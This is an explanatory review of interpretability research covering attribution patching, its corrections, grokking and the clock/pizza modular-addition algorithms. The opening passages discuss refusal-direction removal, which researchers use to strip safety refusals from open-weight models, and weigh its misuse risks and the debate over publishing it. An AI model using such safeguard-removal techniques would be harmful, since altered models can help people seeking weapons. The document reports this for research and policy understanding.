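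Researchers and developers responded mainly by looking for safeguards that are harder to remove. Nanda, who had supervised the project, wrote in a later review of the post that it had inspired at least some research in all the frontier labs, and he singled out a Meta paper on guarding against the technique. Another approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Early research on biological weapons suggests that this helps, and it should hold up better against the removal of refusal, because a model that no longer refuses still can't provide information it never learned.

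Officials took longer to react. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models, and in July CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) discussed them as a terrorism risk. Hosting sites can restrict models made for harmful purposes, but the same model may also have beneficial uses, and restrictions don't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

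### The argument over publishing

Arditi and colleagues argued in the post that publishing created no new risk. Other researchers had already shown that a little finetuning could cheaply undo safety training, and the developers of every model tested had also released a version without safety training. Arditi's team hoped that more evidence that the safeguards were fragile would lead to better ones and inform decisions about releasing the weights of more powerful models.

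The researchers couldn't easily have published the finding without the method, since the test of whether the direction is necessary for refusal is also the way to stop a model refusing. They discussed whether people could already remove safeguards, but said little about how many more would do so if it became easier. Nanda had assumed that anyone who really cared would just finetune a model. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote in his review, because there was real demand for something easier and cheaper.

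He still thought that altered open models would have been available either way, and that the effect on research mattered more than the effect on misuse. He is very likely right about availability, given the other methods in use. The growth in altered models suggests that the ease of this method made a difference, though nobody knows how many of their users would otherwise have finetuned a model, downloaded someone else's finetuned model, or gone without one.

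One reader of the post objected that a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned, so research on refusals mostly helps companies to censor. Nanda replied that he didn't much care about rude words but did care about future models that could help terrorists make biological weapons, and he wanted companies that offer such models online to be able to make them refuse reliably. Another reader thought that developers should not train models that dangerous, or should destroy them once they discover the danger, instead of releasing them with safeguards they hope nobody will get around.

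## Estimating causal effects with gradients

When Arditi and colleagues looked for the circuit behind refusal, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A large model has too many components to test them all this way. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in a forum post, estimates the results of all the patches at once. These estimates are sometimes badly wrong, but researchers have learned a good deal about when this happens by comparing them with the results of real patches.

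### The cost of patching everything

Take again the pair of prompts in which John or Mary gives the bag away. Write a for the value of one activation in the corrupted run, a′ for its value in the clean run, and M for the difference between the logits of " Mary" and " John". Patching the clean value into the corrupted run has the effect

Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

The corrupted run already gives M(a), but computing M(a′) takes a new forward pass (another run of the model from input to output) because the change affects every later layer. Each activation on the list needs its own pass.

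This is manageable for the 168-run map of GPT-2 Small, but that map treated each layer's whole residual stream as one item. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Researchers may also want to patch single edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion neurons to patch on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token. These figures are for one pair of prompts, and guides to patching recommend using many.

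### A straight-line estimate

Attribution patching treats the output as if it changed in a straight line. Let δ = a′ − a be the change that the patch makes. Taylor's theorem gives

M(a + δ) = M(a) + δ · ∇M(a) + terms in δ² and higher powers.

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, a list of numbers for how fast M changes as each entry of a changes while the prompt and the weights stay fixed. If δ is small, the higher terms are tiny. Dropping them leaves the estimate

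Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

The method saves compute by using backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks. Backpropagation works backwards through the model from one output, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. The method therefore needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, and one forward and one backward pass on the corrupted prompt. After that, each estimate takes only some multiplication and addition.

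Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, since its backward pass takes about as much as two. For the heads of GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimated that it reduced compute by a factor of 30,000 compared with patching individually. He admitted that this comparison was somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that mattered.

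The same three passes also cover the edges. If u is the output of an earlier component and v is the input of a later one, the estimate for the edge between them is

(u′ − u) · ∇M(v).

The gradient at v leaves out every other route by which u might affect the output. Compared with exact patching, the gradient approximation saves the most computation on edges, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

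Kramár and colleagues cite similar formulas from 2016 onwards, which researchers used to decide what to prune from a network. Nanda applied the formula to the small, controlled differences between two matched prompts, and said he hadn't come across earlier work that did so.

### Where the straight line fails

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), shows how the estimate can go wrong. It rises steeply around zero and flattens out at both ends, and its slope at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). Suppose that a patch changes x and the output measure is σ(x):

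| Patch moves x | Slope at the start | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| From 6 to 0 | 0.0025 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| From 0 to 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.498 |

For the small step, the estimate is about 8% too high, which hardly matters. Moving from 6 to 0 halves the output, but the function is saturated at 6, meaning its curve is almost flat there, so the estimate is only about 1/34 of the true change. A researcher who ranked components by their estimates would place this one near the bottom and miss it.

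This case is realistic for an attention head, which gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score changes, that token's weight follows exactly this curve. A head that attends almost entirely to one name therefore has a gradient near zero, even if the patch would shift its attention elsewhere.

Moving from 0 to 6 gives the opposite error, an estimate three times too large. Overestimates do less harm than underestimates because the researcher will probably run the real patch on the components with the highest estimates and discover the mistake, but nobody checks the components with low estimates. Nanda made the same argument in the post, and it explains why later work concentrated on false negatives.

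### What the post claimed

Nanda offered attribution patching as a quick way to find hypotheses that researchers would then test with stricter methods. He didn't claim that it was better than activation patching or always reliable. His main evidence was a notebook that ran both methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 Small. They agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, for the parts inside heads and for most whole layers, and the estimates recovered the broad outline of the circuit that earlier researchers had found. They agreed badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. (An MLP layer is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately.)

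Nanda explained both failures by the size of the change. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer seems to work as an extension of the embedding table, so patching it is close to swapping one token for another, which is a large change. The trouble with the residual stream comes largely from normalisation, the rescaling to a standard length before each layer. A change along the stream's own direction alters only its length, which the rescaling undoes, so the gradient in that direction is zero. A patch to one head usually avoids this problem because it is almost at right angles to the stream, but a patch to the whole stream does not. The Anthropic team had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for patches near the last layer, where little computation remains, but normalisation made these inaccurate too. Nanda suggested treating the rescaling factor as a constant.

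He also predicted failures that the notebook didn't test. He expected trouble with attention weights that start very close to 0 or 1, with the early parts of circuits that run through many layers, and with outputs that depend on two features changing together. Ordinary patching of a single activation also fails in the last case.

The post came from an unfinished project that Nanda worked on in February and March 2022. He gave much of the credit to Anthropic's interpretability team, said he would have liked far more data, and invited readers to look for circuits where the method fails.

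The invitation was easy to take up because the post claimed that one number approximates another, and anyone with an open model can compute both. By contrast, no calculation can determine what the refusal direction represents. Checking whether the estimates lead to the right circuit is harder, because even circuits worked out by hand may be incomplete. The first published test ran into this problem.

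### Finding circuits automatically

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimates to edges and credited the derivation to Nanda's post. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge in the model and keeps those with the largest scores. They patched corrupted activations into the clean run, the reverse of what Nanda's post did, so they took gradients on the clean prompt.

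They compared edge attribution patching with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that Conmy had helped develop, which determines which edges to remove by actually patching them. They tested the methods against circuits that researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks: naming the right person, completing the documentation of a Python function, and choosing an end year later than a given start year. Edge attribution patching was the best at separating the edges in the known circuit from the rest on two of the tasks, and ACDC was the best on the third.

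Syed and colleagues then checked whether accurate estimates explained the method's good results, and found that the estimates were inaccurate. On the Python task, they accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit suggested that they were too large by about a factor of two. The estimates were worst for edges that started at the model's embeddings. As the activation moved from its clean to its corrupted value, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start was misleading.

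These results are compatible because the circuit test needs only a rough ordering of the edges. The test also measures agreement with circuits found by human researchers, which Syed and colleagues acknowledged are imperfect. Beating ACDC on this test is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Syed and colleagues also got better results on the Python task by running ACDC on the edges left after edge attribution patching, and recommended using the methods in that order. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and published it at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024.

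The choice of output measure can also limit the method. Researchers often use KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the unpatched model's. Before any patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and so is every estimate.

### False negatives and AtP*

Kramár and colleagues, including Nanda, were the first to systematically test attribution patching against exact patching in larger models. They used Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and looked for important components that attribution patching missed. They found two common kinds of false negative.

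One failure occurs when an attention weight is saturated. It affects estimates for a head's queries and keys, the vectors that the head compares to determine where it attends. The QK fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient's straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model. In the sigmoid example, if x is the score and σ(x) the attention weight, the QK fix would use the true change of −0.498. For all queries and keys together, the extra work takes less compute than two forward passes.

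The other kind of error comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. A method called GradDrop addresses this by recalculating the estimates with the gradient blocked through a different layer each time, then averaging their absolute values. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

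The evidence for cancellation is weaker than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues selected three neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low and GradDrop had ranked more accurately. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as the cancellation explanation requires, but the third had no direct effect. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, so GradDrop was less useful when they averaged over many prompts.

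AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by counting the forward passes each needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to confirm candidates by exact patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in random groups, and AtP* did better still. The methods were only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments, so they don't require carefully matched prompts.

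AtP* can still miss components that matter, so the paper adds a check. After setting aside the top candidates, the researcher patches random subsets of the remaining components and calculates how large an effect they could still contain. This makes the shortcut considerably safer, because it gives a limit for the case at hand rather than a general assurance. However, the study tested only whether the methods ranked components correctly, not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones or how many false positives there were.

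### Averaging several gradients

The sigmoid estimate fails at 6 because it uses only the slope at the starting point. Integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining which inputs matter to a network, uses the average slope between the starting point and the end point. Hanna and colleagues combined it with edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. Five blends were enough. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 gives an estimate of −0.349, which is still too small but large enough to notice.

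Hanna and colleagues also changed the test by corrupting every edge outside a circuit and measuring how much of the model's performance remained, rather than comparing the circuit with one that people had found by hand. A faithful circuit scores close to 1. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of plain edge attribution patching, and often much more faithful.

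One of the largest gaps was on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. The plain method's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. The other methods succeeded because they gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which faithful circuits need. Nanda had singled out that layer as a bad case in his notebook.

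Exact patching still did better in some cases. On the John and Mary task, its circuits quickly passed 0.8, while those of both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the output measure was the logit difference. EAP-IG seems to have helped by getting a few vital edges right rather than by being more accurate overall. Its scores correlated better with the exact ones (above 0.8 on every task), but its total error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking was better only among roughly the top 50 edges.

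Later comparisons mostly support the averaged version. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits of different sizes by how much of the model's performance they keep. EAP-IG scored higher than the plain method in eleven combinations of model and task. The smallest gap was 1.05 against 1.00, and the largest was 3.20 against 1.29. In a shared task based on the benchmark that year, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* explored combining several methods. Other researchers have kept the framework but changed how the gradient passes back through the model, as in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025).

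Newer variants are not always better. EAP-GP averages gradients along a different path to avoid the saturation that can still affect EAP-IG. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested both on the John and Mary task with two models. EAP-IG's average faithfulness scores were 0.87 and 0.60, and EAP-GP's were −0.97 and −0.70. All these methods also need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, and such prompts are hard to write for many kinds of behaviour.

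### Predicting the error

In 2026, researchers began to ask how to tell in advance which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, started from the largest term that the straight-line estimate leaves out,

½ δᵀHδ,

where H holds the second derivatives of the output measure and so describes how its slope changes. They could calculate this term for about three times the cost of a backward pass. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.

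Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than from the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections based on the local curve made the estimates worse, and Zhang and Wang classed the AtP* repairs as corrections of this kind. Their criticism is fair as an account of the total error, but Kramár and colleagues were only trying to keep important components from dropping out of the ranking, and in their tests the repairs helped with that.

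Adding the missing term to the estimate corrects it to some extent, and repeating the calculation at several points along the path corrects it further. For the sigmoid moving from 6 to 0:

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| One slope | −0.015 |
| One slope with the second-order term | −0.059 |
| Five slopes | −0.349 |
| Five slopes with second-order terms | −0.488 |
| Exact | −0.498 |

The reliability score for this patch is about 3, which clearly indicates that the estimate may be unreliable. For the move from 0 to 6, the score is 0 because the curve has no curvature at its midpoint, but the estimate is three times too large. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate when the patch is large. On Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

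In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's error in a GPT-2 example, and that each component's estimate tended to be wrong in the same direction across prompts. They therefore patched a few components exactly and used the errors they found to adjust the other estimates. On single prompts, this lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

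A 2025 list of open problems in the field still included whether the straight-line approximation is good enough, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) offers only a partial answer. The best evidence that its accuracy varies between models comes from robotics. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, too weak to distinguish from chance. For changes to directions in the instructions given to π0.5, the method predicted its largest positive effect where exact patching gave a negative one.

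## Reverse-engineering a network that learned modular addition

Patching and its gradient estimates can show which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. In August 2022, Nanda and Lieberum posted a nearly complete account of how one very small network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network had shown grokking, a jump to correct answers on unseen data long after it had memorised its training data. Once Nanda knew the algorithm, he could follow how it formed during training.

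Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, later tested the account more thoroughly and published it at ICLR.

### Memorising first, generalising later

OpenAI researchers first reported grokking in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. Lieberum reproduced it in a simpler, one-layer transformer and noticed that the weights and activations were strongly periodic, and Nanda then worked out why.

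The network reads three tokens: a number a, a number b and an equals sign. It has four attention heads, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, and the training set contained 30% of them, about 3,800. Each training step (or epoch) used the whole training set, and strong weight decay shrank the weights.

The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 steps, but it still did badly on sums it had not seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 steps.

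### The algorithm

For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The wave cos(wx) repeats every time x grows by 113, so it has the same value at 130 and 17. A network that works with such waves therefore doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder. The number k is the wave's frequency, and there are 56 different frequencies.

The network starts by turning a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). This takes no real computation, because the embedding table can store any value for each of the 113 numbers.

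The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The products are the hard part, since most of what a network does is weighted addition. Attention can multiply, because a weight that depends on the inputs scales the information a head copies. Nanda was surprised to find that the neurons multiply too. They do it approximately, with the same ReLU function as in the Othello probes:

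ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 (cos x + cos y) + 0.43 cos x cos y.

The last term is the product the network needs. The other terms cancel when the output weights combine many neurons.

Finally, the network scores every possible answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this step needs only weighted addition. The network does all this for several frequencies at once and adds the results:

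score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

Each αₖ is a positive weight. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

### A worked sum

If a = 50 and b = 80, the sum is 130, so the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. At c = 17, a+b−c is 113, so every cosine equals 1.

With k = 1 alone, c = 18 scores cos(2π × 112/113) = 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network would need very large weights to turn that margin into a confident prediction, and weight decay penalises large weights. With another frequency, a different wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, the score for c = 18 falls to 0.712, but the score for c = 25 rises to 0.998.

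Nanda's network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have a weight of 1, the scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 alone | k = 14 alone | Five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.998 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.903 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.630 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

The right answer, 17, now scores almost twice as high as 33, and no other wrong answer scores higher than 33. The waves all peak at 17 and mostly cancel elsewhere.

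### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

Nanda first rewrote the embedding table as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 frequencies were strong enough to matter, whereas all of them should have been about equally strong if waves had no special role in the network. The later parts of the network used five of those six. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the weights from the neurons to the logits with an error of less than 0.55%.

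The activations matched the trigonometric identities closely. Along the direction that the output weights use for the cosine at k = 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb),

which is nearly a multiple of cos(w(a+b)). For all ten directions, a single wave in a+b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. Most individual neurons also followed a simple formula. In 433 of the 512, products and sums of waves at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation. The full algorithm, with only five weights αₖ to fit, explained 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million logits.

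An algorithm can fit a network well and still miss what affects its output, so the researchers also replaced parts of the network with the algorithm's predictions and measured the loss on unseen sums. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing at random gives a loss of ln 113, or 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
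| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the waves in a+b in those formulas | 0.00000006 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

The third and fourth changes are the most convincing. Putting the algorithm in the network's place improved the predictions, whereas a rough approximation should have made them worse. Most of what the algorithm leaves out is therefore probably noise. This replacement is a much stricter test than those for the Othello or refusal directions, which showed that a direction matters but not how the network computes it.

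Nanda didn't know why the network used these frequencies or how it had memorised the training sums. He also found a small second change at about 43,000 steps, when the network began to attend to the equals sign. He couldn't explain it, so he analysed the network as it was at 40,000 steps. He disclosed this in a footnote to the post, but the paper doesn't mention it.

### Restricted and excluded loss

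Accuracy on unseen sums barely changes for thousands of steps and then jumps. To see what happens during those steps, Nanda devised two measures based on the five frequencies.

Restricted loss estimates how well the network would do with the new algorithm alone. At a given point in training, one writes the logits as a sum of waves in a and b, keeps only the constant and the waves in a+b at the five frequencies, and calculates the loss from those terms.

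Conversely, excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after removing only the five frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing a few should have little effect on the loss. If the loss rises, the network must be relying on the algorithm even for sums it has memorised.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
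| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network gradually moves from memorised answers to the algorithm, while its performance on the training sums barely changes. The weights shrink throughout this phase, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. The network still gets unseen sums wrong because its memorising part adds misleading scores to them. In the cleanup phase, weight decay removes that part.

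These measurements are good evidence against an earlier suggestion that the network moves at random among equally good solutions until it finds one that generalises. They fit less well with the paper's statement that the algorithm is already in place before the jump, because restricted loss falls faster once the jump begins, which means the algorithm is still improving quickly. The post's description of two overlapping processes seems closer to the data, with the algorithm developing rapidly from step 8,000 to 12,000 and cleanup running from 9,000 to 13,000.

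Neither measure can predict grokking, because researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to keep or remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this limitation as typical of such measures.

### What changed between post and paper

| Claim | Post, August 2022 | Paper, ICLR 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the Fourier algorithm | Detailed evidence from one network | The same evidence, more ablations and 31 other networks |
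| The algorithm forms gradually | Excluded loss for one frequency at a time, and "trig loss" | Excluded loss for all five together; trig loss renamed restricted loss; a new measure of how few frequencies the weights use |
| Training has distinct phases | Five, partly overlapping | Three, then a stable period |
| Grokking needs weight decay | Any amount should be enough in the end | None without regularisation; dropout also works |
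| Grokking comes from phase changes | The most important claim | Speculation in an appendix |
| Phase changes occur throughout large models | Speculation, with implications for AI safety | Left out |

Nanda used "phase change" to mean an abrupt improvement in one capability. He thought phase changes happen when a circuit has several parts that are useless without each other. At first, improving any one part helps little, but each improvement makes the others more useful, so progress accelerates. In support, he showed abrupt improvements on other small tasks, such as adding five-digit numbers. The network did not grok with unlimited data, but with only 700 examples it memorised first and generalised later.

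The post had warned that this explanation "could easily be totally wrong". Moving it to an appendix was reasonable because the evidence came from a few toy tasks and Nanda had fully interpreted the circuit in only one of them.

Chan carried out most of the new robustness analysis. Four networks with the same design but different random starting weights all learned the algorithm, though with three or four frequencies each, and not the same ones. Removing those frequencies made each network worse than chance, and removing all the others improved it. The remaining 27 networks varied more:

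| Networks | Number | Frequencies used | Variation in logits explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 40% to 90% of the sums | 6 | 2–5 | 64–99% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84–92% |
| Addition modulo 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 89–98% |
| Addition modulo 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95–99% |
| Dropout instead of weight decay | 6 | 5–9 | 71–89% |

Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of the algorithm.

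Grokking itself was much less robust. Networks trained on at least 60% of the sums generalised immediately, and those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 steps. With a modulus of 53, the network never generalised at the original strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength, which counts against the post's view that any amount is enough. With a modulus of 401, no setting produced grokking, because the networks generalised either immediately or not at all.

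The lower percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they look. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from a rival, the pizza algorithm, and found that the Fourier formula still explained 81% of their variation, so a fit of about 80% doesn't show which of the two algorithms a network uses.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a competing algorithm in networks trained on addition modulo 59. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock because it adds two angles, as we do when working out what time it will be in three hours.

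The pizza algorithm also places each number on a circle, at the angle wa or wb, but it averages the two points instead of adding the angles. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ).

This contains half the angle the network needs. The network can double it without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

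|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. In the earlier example, with k = 1, the first factor is 0.67 for 50 and 80, but only 0.014 for 0 and 56. Because 0 and 56 lie on almost opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and provides little information about the answer. The network has to rely on other frequencies for such pairs. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks got 32.8% of sums right with its main circle alone and 91.4% with three circles.

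They compared a network with ordinary attention to one in which attention was fixed and gave the same weight to every position:

| Measure | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| How little the right answer's score depends on a−b (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Similarity of the gradients for the two inputs | 33% | 99% |

Both measures suggest that the first network uses the clock algorithm and the second uses the pizza algorithm. The pizza algorithm's averaging treats the two inputs alike, so their gradients should match, while the clock algorithm's multiplication generally makes them differ. When only one circle was left in the second network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

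Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks, this change happened at a higher share.

Nanda's network had ordinary attention, so the clock algorithm remains the best account of how it works. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still uses that kind of network as a well-understood starting point, and gives it several "languages" with separate tokens for the same numbers. Nanda also reported in the post that a network without attention learned the same algorithm. But that network may have used the pizza algorithm, since Zhong and colleagues' network with fixed attention did.

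Their results also cast doubt on how general either algorithm is. Among one-layer networks that got every held-out sum right, only 34% had circular embeddings. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how these compute the answer. Their test for a circle was strict, though, so it may have excluded some networks that use waves less tidily.

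### Disputed accounts of other groups

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines two elements into a third and can always be undone. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the order of two rearrangements can change the result.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which Nanda co-wrote, extended the Fourier algorithm to all finite groups. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed algorithm computes ρ(ab) and scores each answer c by

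trace( ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) ),

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and c⁻¹ undoes c. In modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2 cos θ, so the score becomes 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the Fourier algorithm again.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gave a different account of networks trained on S5 and on S6, the group of rearrangements of six objects. A smaller group inside a larger one divides the larger group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For instance, a 20-element group inside S5 divides S5 into six cosets. Almost every neuron had roughly the same value for all the elements in a coset, so the network might find the answer by combining information from different neurons about which coset contains the answer.

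*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly, but that neither explains precisely how they combine to give the answer. The paper offers a third account and a demanding test of it. A program uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, faster than trying every input. If the explanation is wrong, the proof gives a poor guarantee. On 100 networks trained on S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The test also found networks that the new account doesn't fit.

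*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines mathematically whether training leads networks to learn the basic building blocks of any finite group's representations.

### Attempts at a single account

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. In a network that adds modulo 59, the activation of a neuron with frequency 15 repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. If the neuron responds strongly to some number, it also responds to the numbers four above and four below. The neurons at one frequency narrow the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the neurons at other frequencies narrow it down further. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders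 after several divisions.

The worked sum shows the same effect. At k = 14, the answers 17, 25 and 33 all score above 0.99, and the other frequencies separate them. This explains what the two algorithms have in common, but they still differ. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) says that one adds angles, which requires multiplication, while the other adds vectors, which doesn't. Predicting which inputs are difficult for a network still requires knowing which algorithm it uses.

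Other researchers have tried to derive the algorithm from the training process. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a simplified network learns one frequency at a time, starting with the strongest in the encoding of the numbers. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds a similar order in networks that combine a whole sequence of group elements. These findings only partly answer Nanda's question about why his network learned its particular five frequencies. He encoded each number as a single 1 among zeros, which contains every frequency equally, so the random starting weights probably determined which ones the network learned. The simplified network also trains on every possible sum, so it can't show the delay between memorising and generalising.

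The algorithm also extends to multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two powers of g means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a clock by relabelling each number with its exponent. As with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello, the pattern appeared once the researchers described the inputs in the terms the network uses.

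### Later explanations of grokking

In 2023, Varma and colleagues developed the idea that grokking is a competition between two circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that implements the general algorithm. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general one needs weights of about the same size. Above a critical number of examples, the general circuit reaches the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The network switches to it late because it takes longer to learn.

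According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account correctly predicted two new effects. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too few examples. The other is "semi-grokking", a late jump to only partial accuracy. Successful predictions are better evidence than Nanda had for his original explanation, which he worked out after seeing the results.

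More recent experiments test which training settings lead to grokking. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. At learning rates between about 0.9 and 2.4, networks only memorised the training sums with a weight decay of 0.00003, grokked with 0.00012, and learned the training sums but then forgot them with 0.0012. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that these settings matter more than the network's design.

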